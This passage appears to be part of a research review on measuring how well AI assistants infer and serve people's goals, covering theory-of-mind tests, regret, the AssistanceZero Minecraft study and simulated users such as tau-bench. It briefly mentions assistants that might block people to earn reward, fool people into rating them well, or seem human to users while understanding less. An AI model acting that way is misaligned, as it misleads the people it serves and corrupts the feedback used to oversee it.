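Marcus and Davis's main example of task selection is a study of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. A model that combined Newtonian physics with slightly imprecise perception predicted these judgements closely. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to balance beams, which involve the same physics of weight and leverage. For a wide range of beams, it predicted that people would always be right, but children and many adults make mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring how far they are from the middle. The comparison is imperfect because the people who judged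 the towers were MIT students, who may be unusually good at physics. Still, a researcher who had tested only towers would have greatly overestimated how well people reason about physics.

Their main example of model selection concerns language. Suppose a listener sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and hears a speaker refer to one of them as "blue." In Michael Frank and Noah Goodman's model, speakers choose a word in proportion to how specific it is. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so someone who means the blue circle says "blue" a third of the time. Someone who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "square" also fits two objects. If the objects start out equally likely, the listener should give the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

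The proportional rule is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, if the penalty for a word is the logarithm of the number of objects it fits. A perfectly rational speaker would always use the most specific word and never call the circle "blue," so a listener who heard "blue" would be certain the speaker meant the square. Marcus and Davis show that people's bets on what the speaker meant fit the proportional rule closely and the rational one poorly, though the rational rule is standard in decision theory. They also object that the researchers told people in the speaker's role to divide $100 between the possible words, which discouraged all-or-nothing answers. They suspect that everyone would have said "circle" in a natural conversation.

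Goodman, Frank and colleagues replied to the critique in *Relevant and Robust* (2015). Frank had set out part of the defence in a 2014 blog post, *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)*. He pointed out that the model had no numerical settings fitted to the data, that he and his co-authors had already used the same choice rule on a separate dataset in 2009, and that repeats of the experiment had given very similar results. In his view, the complaint about model selection repeated the one about task selection, because it showed only that researchers should try the model on more tasks.

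Marcus and Davis accepted part of this in *Still searching for principles*. They agreed that this line of research had used its choice rule consistently, but noted that Bayesian models of other abilities use different rules, with no general principle for choosing between them. For one study of infants, they counted 43 hypotheses the babies might have considered and more than 7,500 models a theorist could have built, all about equally plausible.

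The two sides also disagreed about the word "optimal." Goodman and colleagues wrote that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis," which Marcus and Davis thought sidestepped the problem. The remark is fair but limited. A conclusion can be the best one given certain assumptions even when other assumptions are also reasonable. Griffiths and colleagues (2012) had made a similar point, describing the Bayesian framework as a way to generate hypotheses rather than a claim that people are optimal. But if many sets of assumptions are reasonable, a model's good fit does not show that people use its particular set.

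Frank answers the charge that he and Goodman adjusted their model to suit the data, but his defence doesn't settle how far the match extends, which matters more for human-likeness as a standard. In the tests of CLIPS and SIPS, the developers chose the scenes, and for SIPS they also tuned the rival method's β towards human answers. A more demanding test would fix β and the choice rule in advance and let someone else choose the scenes. Some of those scenes should be the equivalent of balance beams, where the reasoning looks familiar but people tend to get it wrong. The woman with the key ring would be a good example, because a model said to judge as onlookers do should wrongly predict that she is about to drive to work.

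## Does a good score mean that people are helped?

An assistant could correctly predict that the woman with the key ring is going to fetch the post, but it could still open the garage and leave her without light at the letterbox.

*Theory of mind* usually means the ability to work out what others believe, want and will do. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict a partner's behaviour, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to respond well to it. People normally use their predictions when they decide what to do, so we can learn a fair amount about how a person will act by testing their predictions. Riemer and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for language models, and that most tests of them measure only the literal kind.

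They measure the functional kind by *regret*, the reward a system misses by not giving the best response to its partner:

regret = Σₜ (rₜ* − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward the system gets in round t, and rₜ* is the reward it would have got from the best response. In the earlier example with two red keys, one key leaves 4 steps of work for a principal who wants the yellow gem, and the other leaves 6, so fetching the second key has a regret of 2 steps. It may still have been the sensible choice at the time, because regret compares the assistant with a response chosen in full knowledge of the partner. Even a very good assistant will therefore have some regret.

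The clearest results come from rock, paper, scissors. The opponent picks one move and repeats it for 100 rounds. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the best response earns 1 point every round. A player who chooses at random earns 0 on average, so their average regret is 1 point per round.

| System | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
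|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023, predicted nearly all of its opponent's moves but played hardly better than chance. The DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before it answers, played almost perfectly but predicted rather badly, perhaps because how it answers questions about its opponent has little to do with how it picks moves. A test of prediction alone would have ranked Llama-2 above DeepSeek, even though it was the weaker player.

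Reminding a model of its prediction doesn't necessarily fix this. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B both the payoffs and the opponent's actual next move, its regret was still 0.238 per round. The simple program, which had to learn both by playing, had a regret of 0.083.

These are old models, and the DeepSeek result shows that a language model can learn to beat an opponent this simple. But the DeepSeek model's regret rose to 0.906 against an opponent that responded to the model's moves. The second result is more relevant because people also respond to their assistants.

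*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a description of a speaker's beliefs, desires and other mental states, and asks which of four continuations of the conversation fits. The paper calls this functional theory of mind, but nobody in the test acts or receives help, so it is closer to what Riemer and colleagues call literal theory of mind.

### Answering questions about a partner and working with one

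*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to belief questions and joint work on the same tasks. Two to four agents controlled by language models share a simulated house, and no people take part. Each agent has some private information, is barred from certain rooms and can send only a few messages.

In one task, a picture frame has to go on a particular kitchen cabinet. One agent knows which cabinet but can't enter the kitchen. Another knows that the frame is in a closet it can't enter. A third can fetch the frame but knows neither fact. In the recorded attempt, the agent that knew the right cabinet spent 15 turns on other jobs before mentioning which one it was. By then, the second agent had guessed a cabinet, and the third had put the frame on the wrong one.

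A team solves a task if every object ends up where it should be. At the end, each agent also answers questions about what the others know, such as what another agent would say if asked whether a cabinet is open. Every model attempted each task three times, and the main criterion requires success in all three because a single success could be luck. On the hard tasks, the seven models answered an average of 45% of these questions correctly, but none solved any of these tasks all three times.

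That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 45% is for single attempts and the zero is for three attempts in a row. The table averages the published results over the seven models and compares scores for the same number of attempts.

| Tasks | Beliefs, single attempt | Tasks, single attempt | Beliefs, all three | Tasks, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19% | 19% | 6% | 6% |
| Hard | 45% | 5% | 16% | 0% |

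A model that solves a task 5% of the time will solve it three times in a row about once in 8,000 tries, so the zero adds little information beyond the 5%. The gap between 45% and 5% is still large. On the standard tasks, however, there is no gap on average, and five of the seven models did at least as well on the tasks as on the questions.

The way Juneja and colleagues produced the tasks probably explains part of this difference. A coding program wrote new tasks from examples of earlier ones, most of which current models had failed (80% for the standard set and 90% for the hard one). The researchers also describe accepting a new task only if a model failed it when information was private and solved it when every agent knew everything. This selects for failures of action but not for failures on the belief questions, so it lowers the models' task scores relative to their belief scores. The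 models' scores on the belief questions more than doubled from the standard to the hard tasks, which suggests that the hard tasks came with easier questions.

The questions are also easier than the tasks in other ways. A question about whether a cabinet is open has few possible answers, so a guess will often be right, but guessing won't complete a household task. The agents answer after the task is over, when they may know things they didn't know while acting. And a task fails if a single object is out of place, even if a teammate misplaced it.

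In some tasks, agents have private goals as well as the shared one. One agent was told to get a fridge closed while the team needed it open. When it closed the fridge, the researchers counted this as sabotage, though it may have been following its instructions. Missing attempts also count as failures, which affected three of the seven models.

There is still decent evidence that poor coordination caused many of the failures. The check with full information shows that the tasks are physically possible. When the task writer could also put advice about who should tell whom into the agents' private notes, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, although the tasks were different. The researchers also read 40 failures and attributed 37 to coordination problems, such as a fact that reached a teammate too late or a request to enter a forbidden room. Some of these judgements are debatable.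 In one case, an agent opened a fridge and told nobody, but success depends only on whether the fridge is open, so its silence can't have directly caused the failure.

The size of the gap is therefore uncertain. The paper describes 150 tasks, but the published percentages are consistent with only about 40 in each set. A more serious limitation for someone choosing an assistant is that every partner was a language model. A person might have asked which cabinet before moving the frame, or ignored a message that a model would have read.

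### When better inference means less help

Even an assistant that uses its inferences well may have to choose between learning more and doing the work. Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, point out that staying close to a person may improve predictions of what the person will do, while the most useful work may be elsewhere. They give this as a reason for their assistant's design, but they did not measure it.

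They define help as the cost the principal saves:

improvement = cost when working alone − cost with the assistant

In their example, a principal needs 17 steps to reach a goal behind a blue door. If the assistant fetches the key and opens the door in advance, the principal needs only 11, an improvement of 6 steps. The improvement can also be negative, for instance if the assistant walks off with a key the principal needs.

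Suppose the principal has two equally likely goals. Preparing for the right one immediately saves 6 steps, and preparing for the wrong one saves none, so an assistant that acts immediately saves 3 steps on average. If the assistant first follows the principal for a while, its best guess becomes right 80% of the time, but a right guess then saves only 3 steps, for an average of 0.8 × 3, or 2.4. Waiting therefore makes the assistant more accurate but less helpful. If a right guess after waiting saved 5 steps, waiting would save 4 on average and be the better choice.

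Shen and colleagues deal with this by combining the two jobs. Their assistant updates the probability of each goal while it works, and picks the task with the highest expected saving across the goals that are still possible. It can start walking towards the blue key before it is sure of the goal, and turn round if the principal does something unexpected.

Help can also remove evidence. If an assistant opens a locked door for the principal, the principal never has to fetch the key, and the assistant loses a clue about which room the principal was heading for. Most accuracy tests only let the assistant watch, so they can't show either effect.

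### Copying a helper or planning to help

One way to build a helpful assistant is to train it to copy people who are good at helping. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compares copying with planning in a house-building game based on Minecraft. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house, but the assistant doesn't. Both can move around a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells and place or break blocks. The assistant can't ask questions, so it has to infer the design from what the person builds and removes.

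There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many to give each one a probability. The planning assistant, AssistanceZero, instead estimates how likely each type of block is in each cell of the finished house. A correct change earns both players 1 point, and a wrong one costs them 1. If the assistant thinks a block belongs in a cell with probability p, placing it is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

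points on average, ignoring any later effects. That is 0.6 points when p is 0.8 and −0.2 when p is 0.4. AssistanceZero also predicts what the person will do next, simulates possible sequences of moves by both players, and picks the move with the best expected result. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require very little knowledge of the design. Decorations require much more.

Laidlaw and colleagues built two assistants for comparison. One learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the builder's next action, and performed that action when it was confident, much as a code-completion tool does. The other, the copying assistant, began as this predictor and then learned to imitate an experienced human helper. The table shows how much each assistant helped a simulated builder and how people rated it after playing with it.

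| Assistant | Builder's actions (simulated) | Share of house built by assistant (simulated) | Helpfulness rating by people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Predictor | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Copying assistant | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

The predictor's result is a practical example of having literal theory of mind without functional theory of mind. The predictor learned what a builder would do next, but taking that action for the builder doesn't necessarily help. A person about to place a block gains little if the assistant places it a moment earlier, and would gain more if the assistant worked on the other side of the house.

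Each of the 16 participants in the human study was assigned a different house and built it five times. After a practice attempt, they built it once alone, once with the copying assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human helper. The researchers varied the order of these four attempts because people get faster as they learn a house, and they told participants nothing about their partners.

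With AssistanceZero, people placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone. The researchers used a one-sided test for a reduction, which is easier to pass than a test for any difference. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the other wrong ones. They described the copying assistant as not helpful at all.

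The 90% intervals for AssistanceZero and the copying assistant are far apart, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 16 people. The intervals for AssistanceZero and the expert just touch at 3.5. The expert's lead is probably real, but it depends on how good this one expert was.

This is good evidence that copying a skilled helper can produce an unskilled one, but not that copying can't work, because the copying assistant learned from recordings of only nine games with a human helper. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings, so careless training is an unlikely explanation, but nine games can include only a few of the situations that come up in a new house. AssistanceZero could practise in as many simulated games as the researchers had time to run, though it also depended on human data, because the simulated builder had learned partly from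 recordings of people. The result might be different if the copying assistant had thousands of recorded games to learn from, or if the comparison were run in a setting other than Minecraft.

The study is also not evidence against human-likeness, because the most human-like partner was the human, who got the highest rating. An assistant that learns from people can still behave unlike them, and this one contributed almost nothing to the simulated builds, which no competent human helper would do. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't measure how closely either assistant's choices matched the expert's, so AssistanceZero may have been the more human-like of the two, even though it never copied a helper.

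Two smaller experiments with a simulated builder tested whether better inference leads to better help. One removed a safeguard that stops AssistanceZero's estimates from being biased towards the houses it has seen most recently. Without it, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from 25% to 18%, and the builder's actions rose from 154 to 167. The margins of error overlap, so the result only suggests that worse inference leads to less help.

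The other experiment used PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error without a separate planning step. The best PPO assistant built 7.2% of the house. Training it to predict the goal as well lowered that to 2.8% and left the number of actions the builder took unchanged at 191. Learning to predict the goal evidently did little to help an assistant that had no good way to turn predictions into actions. This matches what Riemer and colleagues found with Llama-2.

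### Does sounding human help?

One argument for human-likeness was that people find it easier to work with a partner who thinks as they do. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Two partners see the same ten abstract figures, made of simple geometric shapes. One describes a figure and the other has to pick it out, and they swap roles every round. When the person describes and the model picks, the model has to infer the person's goal from ten options.

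Each pair played 50 rounds, so every figure came up five times. Two people usually settle on short names for the figures. They might describe one in a sentence at first, saying it seems to be skating, and later call it "ice skater". The first experiment compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 models, and mixed pairs.

| Pair | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Words per description at the end |
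|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |
| Two GPT-5 models | 56% | 99% | 56 |

GPT-5 could play the game, since two copies of it ended up playing it almost perfectly. They used long descriptions of triangles and angles, whereas people mostly compared the figures to familiar things. In mixed pairs, people often suggested names that the model didn't adopt.

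In the second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They had adjusted these instructions in games between models until the descriptions looked human. Then 142 people played with either another person, this version of GPT-5 or the original.

The new instructions made exchanges with people much shorter and somewhat more accurate, though the evidence for the gain in accuracy is fairly weak (p = 0.04). Participants rated the new version higher than the original on every question, including how helpful it was and how well it adapted to them. Mixed pairs used descriptions no longer than people's, but they were still clearly less accurate than pairs of people. Participants also rated human partners higher on every question.

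The new version was better at seeming human than at working with people. 59% of the people who played with it thought their partner was human, compared with 12% of those who played with the original and 84% of those who played with a real person. An assistant like this could lead people to expect understanding it doesn't have, which is the danger of partial resemblance raised earlier.

The instructions changed how the model talked, but human-likeness concerns what it infers and how it chooses to help. Jones and colleagues think partners need to see the figures in similar ways before they can agree on names for them. If so, a model with more human-like judgements would do better with people, which would support using human-likeness as a criterion. Their experiments don't test this directly, because GPT-5 differs from a human partner in many ways besides how it sees the figures. A more direct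 test would compare models that speak in the same style but differ in how much they agree with people about what the figures look like.

### Measuring help directly

In both studies with people, the researchers learned how helpful the assistant was by looking at results and asking the participants. Each of the four common measures can give a good score to an unhelpful assistant.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
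|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Whether the principal gets the result, or how much of it | The principal may have done all the work |
| Effort | The principal's actions, steps or words | Effort also falls if the principal gives up |
| Time | How long the principal is busy | A faster result may be a worse one |
| Ratings | How helpful people say the assistant was | People may approve of an assistant that only seems helpful |

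The Minecraft experiments include an example of why it helps to report effort together with completion. One of the unsuccessful PPO assistants reduced the simulated builder's actions from 200 to 194, but the share of the house that the pair completed also fell, from 70.8% to 68.2%. The builder completed about 0.35% of the house per action either way, so the assistant had saved no work.

The amount of work the assistant does can be a misleading measure of help. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own correct actions might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could take those actions itself. Shen and colleagues instead measure how much the principal improves over working alone. This measure doesn't reward blocking the principal unless they really end up with less to do, but it requires a version of the task without the assistant, like the solo builds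 in the Minecraft study.

An assistant can also save people time without saving them effort. In the earlier study of image descriptions, people finished sooner with the trained assistant, although they had to read and write more. Whether that counts as less effort depends on the person, and the easiest way to find out is to ask them. Ratings can also reflect irritation, distraction and the work of checking what the assistant did, none of which appears in a count of blocks. But people can only judge what they notice, so someone who is pleased with an answer that contains a hidden mistake will rate it highly. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an assistant can fool people into giving it good feedback for actions that didn't help.

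To find out whether accuracy or human-likeness predicts any of these results, researchers would have to score a range of assistants on both criteria and then have people use them. Neither study with people did this. In the CLIPS tests, the full program and its two reduced versions ranked in the same order on accuracy, human-likeness and plan length when all three stopped updating after the instruction, but the principal was a program, not a person. Three systems would also rank in the same order on two unrelated measures one time in six by chance. With twelve assistants, a correlation between a score and the benefit to people would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The assistants would also need to differ in more than general ability, because a stronger model may both infer goals better and plan better without the better inference causing the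 better planning.

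## Can simulated users stand in for real people?

Studies with real people are slow and expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues had 16 people try their assistants, but they ran each assistant through 1,000 houses with a program playing the builder. Most tests of assistants rely on *simulated users* like this one. The researcher gives the program its goal, so the right answer is always known, and the program doesn't get tired or better at the task between one assistant and the next. Developers also train assistants with simulated users, because training takes far more practice than people would sit through.

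The result then depends on how the program behaves. If a simulated shopper's first message asks for a vanilla cake for 12 with no dairy, the assistant has nothing left to infer. Something like this happened in Sikes and Sreedharan's study, where the model playing the person sometimes listed its goals outright. Although an assistant can be useful without resembling a person, a simulated user has to resemble one, at least in the ways that affect how hard the assistant's job is.

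### Cooks who have only played with themselves

An early warning came from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks sharing a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Both earn 20 points per soup.

Programs often learn games by *self-play*, practising with copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistakes only help. In a shared task, a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if the program didn't expect it. Suppose that in one of the kitchens, a person is standing near a finished soup and a stack of dishes, while the program faces a pot that needs another onion. The best plan is for the person to add the onion and the program to serve the soup, but the person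 will probably just pick up a dish. A program that expects perfect play will also go for a dish, so nobody adds the onion.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in half. They trained one program on each half to copy what people did in each situation, a method called *behaviour cloning*. One clone served as a practice partner and the other replaced a person in the tests. Using two clones matters because a program tested with its practice partner may only have learned that partner's quirks.

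The self-play programs scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the test clone. Programs that had practised with the other clone did much better with it. Practising with a clone also helped with real people in most kitchens, significantly in some, but the advantage was smaller. The simulated test therefore identified the better training method but overestimated its advantage. The clone also predicted these people's actions rather poorly, yet practising with it still helped.

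A practice partner doesn't have to be a copy of a person, though. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) trained a cooking program with a varied group of self-play partners, including versions saved partway through their training, which were presumably clumsy. The resulting program scored higher with new human partners than one trained with a clone of human play, and people strongly preferred it. Variety can evidently make up for a lack of human-likeness in training, but not in testing, because a score with a group of clumsy programs doesn't show how the assistant would do with people.

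### Predicting a builder's next move

A common way to measure how human-like a simulated user is uses *cross-entropy*, which is log loss applied to actions. At each moment in a recording of a real person, the simulated user gives a probability to every possible next action. If aₜ is the action the person took at step t, and the recording has T steps, then

cross-entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(aₜ | everything before step t)

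A lower cross-entropy is better, but even a perfect model wouldn't reach zero, because nobody is completely predictable. Raising e to the power of minus the cross-entropy gives the typical probability the model assigned to the person's actual move. For example, a cross-entropy of 1.89 corresponds to about 15%.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders for their Minecraft game, using 18 recorded games by five people. Two simply try to earn as much reward as possible. Three are clones, trained to imitate people in games they played alone, games they played with a human helper, or both. The other three each combine one of the clones with planning. They search ahead for moves that earn reward, while favouring moves to which the clone gives a high probability. The table shows both reward-driven builders, plus the clone trained on all the recordings and the planning builder that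 uses it. The cross-entropy figures are for people building alone.

| Builder | Cross-entropy | Typical probability of the person's move | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 0.0005% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 15% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with planning | 1.98 | 14% | 75% | 91% |
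| People | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-driven builders are unlike people on both measures. The game has over 20,000 possible actions, and giving each the same probability would produce a cross-entropy of about 9.9. The PPO builder's predictions were worse than this uniform guess, which can happen when a model is too confident. The PPO builder approximates the Boltzmann rule, which predicted human judgements well in small mazes, but this version of the rule was a very poor model of people building houses. A different amount of randomness might have helped.

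The clone predicts people's moves slightly better than the clone with planning, but it builds far too slowly. Cross-entropy misses this because it tests each prediction in a situation that a real person reached, while a clone building a house by itself has to continue from its own mistakes. If the clone had a 1% chance of going wrong at each move and didn't know how to recover, a test of single moves would barely detect the problem, but after 100 moves the clone would still be on track only 37% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that small errors add up in this way, and 18 recordings can't show how people would recover from mistakes they never made. Planning helps because the builder can work out from any position which blocks are still missing.

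More planning makes the builder faster but less predictive. At the strongest setting the researchers tried, it finished 82% of the house in ten minutes with a cross-entropy of 2.28, compared with 65% and 1.91 at the weakest. They chose the setting in between partly because it matched people's speed, so that match isn't independent evidence that the builder is human-like.

Speed is a crude measure, because a program could work at a human pace in an order no person would choose. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) also looks at how partners in *Overcooked* divide the work. It compares cloned cooks with people by the share of the onions each player puts in the pot and the share of the soups each delivers. The division of work is probably more relevant than speed for testing an assistant, since a partner who insists on delivering every soup needs different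 help from one who never delivers any.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each of the eight builders and tested each assistant with all eight. The builders that combined cloning and planning produced the best assistants, and the reward-driven builders produced the worst. Cross-entropy therefore identified the worst builders to train with, but not the best. However, only one of these assistants was tested with people, so we don't know whether people would have noticed the difference between them.

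### Customers who are too cooperative

For language-model assistants, the simulated user is usually another language model told whom to play. In τ-bench, a widely used test, the simulated user plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The assistant can look up and change records, and a program checks whether the final database is correct.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same assistant, GPT-5.2. They then scored each simulated user from 0 to 100 on an index with six equally weighted parts.

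| Part of the index | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 49% of GPT-4o's messages had polite words, against 15% of people's |
| Information | How much the customer reveals, and how early | UserLM-8B gave 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers) per message, against people's 2.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of messages, against 7.3% for people |
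| Reaction to errors | Frustration, blame, changes of plan | GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, against 8.4% for people |
| Outcomes | The assistant's success rate on easier and harder tasks | 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users |
| Ratings | Answers to a survey after the conversation | GPT-5.1 rated the assistant much more human-like than people did |

For each behaviour in the first four parts, the score is

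2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

where M is the simulated user's rate and H is people's. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness. It scores only 7 for very short messages, which make up 1% of its messages and 29% of people's. Comparing groups of people with one another gives an overall index of 92.7, which serves as a rough noise ceiling. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and models with greater general ability were not reliably better at playing customers. Because the index compares averages, a high score doesn't show that a simulated user resembles any individual customer.

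These differences make the assistant's job easier, as in one task where a customer wants to return an air purifier but doesn't know the order number. When the assistant asked for identification, a real participant typed just a name and a postcode, and the exchange took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained in full sentences which details it had and which it lacked, and finished in three turns. The assistant was more successful with most general-purpose simulated users than with people. It was less successful with four models built to imitate users or human behaviour, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models were bad at following the role-play instructions.

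Simulated users also rated the experience more highly than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, on a question with three possible answers, and its overall rating was higher by 18% of the scale. However, it was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the task was complete.

The automatic check of the database can't replace asking people. Participants thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check counted as failures. They may have been wrong, because customers can't see the database and may not notice a wrong entry. But the check accepts only one final state, and there may be other good ways to solve the customer's problem.

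The participants were also imperfect stand-ins for real customers, because they were playing a role and had no money or travel plans at stake. The researchers kept only conversations that passed an automatic quality check. In a test on 51 conversations, the check rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had judged acceptable. If it tended to reject messy but genuine conversations, real customers could differ from simulated ones even more than the study suggests.

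Telling the model to act more like a person didn't work well. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration, among other things. It became less polite, which was an improvement, but it also began to express doubt twice as often as people do, after previously doing so about as often. On the 50 tasks tested, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

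### Which people does the simulation resemble?

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They ran GPT-4o as the assistant on all 115 shop tasks in τ-bench. It succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, a gap of almost 9 points. The true difference may be smaller, because each figure is an average of only three runs and this is the widest gap among four simulated users. Still, someone comparing two assistants tested with different simulated users could easily mistake a gap like this for a real improvement.

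The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by GPT-4o's success rate over five runs with a simulated customer (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%). Its average success rate with simulated customers on these 18 tasks was therefore 50%.

With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%, close to the average with simulated customers partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The assistant succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with them 60% of the time. Across the six levels of simulated success, the average gap, ignoring direction, was 15.1 points.

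Part of this gap would exist even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones. An assistant that succeeds at a task a fifth of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the tasks in the 0% group probably looked harder than they were. The assistant would do better on those tasks in new runs, with real or simulated customers. A fairer comparison would use new simulated runs on the same 18 tasks.

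This problem is much less likely to explain the differences between groups, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. By design, the first group was White and the second was Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between them. But the simulated results would still have misled a developer more about how well the assistant served the second group.

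The country results are less certain. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 15.6 points in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. With about 40 people per group, chance would produce a gap of roughly 5 points even with a perfect simulated user, so the order of these groups could easily change in another sample.

The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of those with people, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. People made ambiguous requests, misunderstood things or followed only part of their instructions. An assistant that infers goals well should be able to recover from some of these problems, so a developer who studied only the simulated failures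 could overlook much of what the assistant needs to learn.

### Does practising with a more human-like user help?

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) judges simulated users by their effect on the assistants trained with them. One simulated user is a language model told to play a person. Another is the same model after further training on what people wrote in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each simulated user has a goal that the assistant can't see. Language models that can see the goal score the conversation, and the assistant learns from those scores.

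The researchers trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. Participants chose the reply they preferred at each turn, for at least five turns. The table compares those choices with the assistants' average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, in simulated conversations.

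| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real messages | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user improved by 20 points in conversations with that user, but people had no clear preference between it and the untrained assistant. Conversations with the role-playing user also showed almost no difference between the two trained assistants, although people preferred the one trained with the more realistic user 57.3% of the time.

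The more realistic user did separate the two trained assistants. But it also gave the assistant trained with the role-playing user a 12-point advantage over the untrained one, which people didn't notice. The simulated conversations covered more kinds of request than the three writing tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The language models that scored the conversations may also have rewarded qualities that people didn't care about, a problem that a more realistic simulated user wouldn't fix.

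Suh and colleagues tested more variants on WildBench, where an assistant writes the next reply in a real conversation and language models grade it against a checklist. Starting the practice conversations with a real person's message, or giving the role-playing user a personality such as "impatient", produced better assistants, but neither change matched training with the simulated user trained on real messages. That user's advantage over the basic role-player was largest for creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points on the checklist, and was not significant for mathematics or coding. This makes sense if realistic practice mainly helps an assistant adapt to what someone wants, which matters less when a problem has a single correct answer.

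Making the role-playing model larger didn't significantly improve the assistants, but making the model trained on real messages larger did. Its larger versions also predicted real users' words better. Unlike among the Minecraft builders, better prediction of people accompanied better training, although there were only three sizes to compare.

This is decent evidence that practising with a more human-like simulated user produces an assistant that people prefer, but human-likeness may not be the reason. A simulated user trained on real conversations is also more varied than one playing a role, and in the cooking game variety worked without any human data. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare simulated users that are equally varied but differ in how closely they resemble people.

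It is also unclear whether a resemblance score would identify the best simulated user for an assistant to practice with. UserLM-8B, which learned from real users' messages in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' simulated user, scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below many ordinary models role-playing as users. It may imitate airline customers poorly but still be useful for practicing writing tasks. None of these studies measured both resemblance and usefulness for practice in the same simulated users.

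### What simulation can and can't establish

Simulation works well for controlled experiments on an assistant's reasoning, because the researcher can repeat a situation exactly and remove one piece of evidence at a time. It also helps find faults. An assistant that fails when a simulated customer gives only a name and a postcode has a real weakness, because real customers sometimes give only that too. A success is weaker evidence, because the simulated customer may have made the task too easy.

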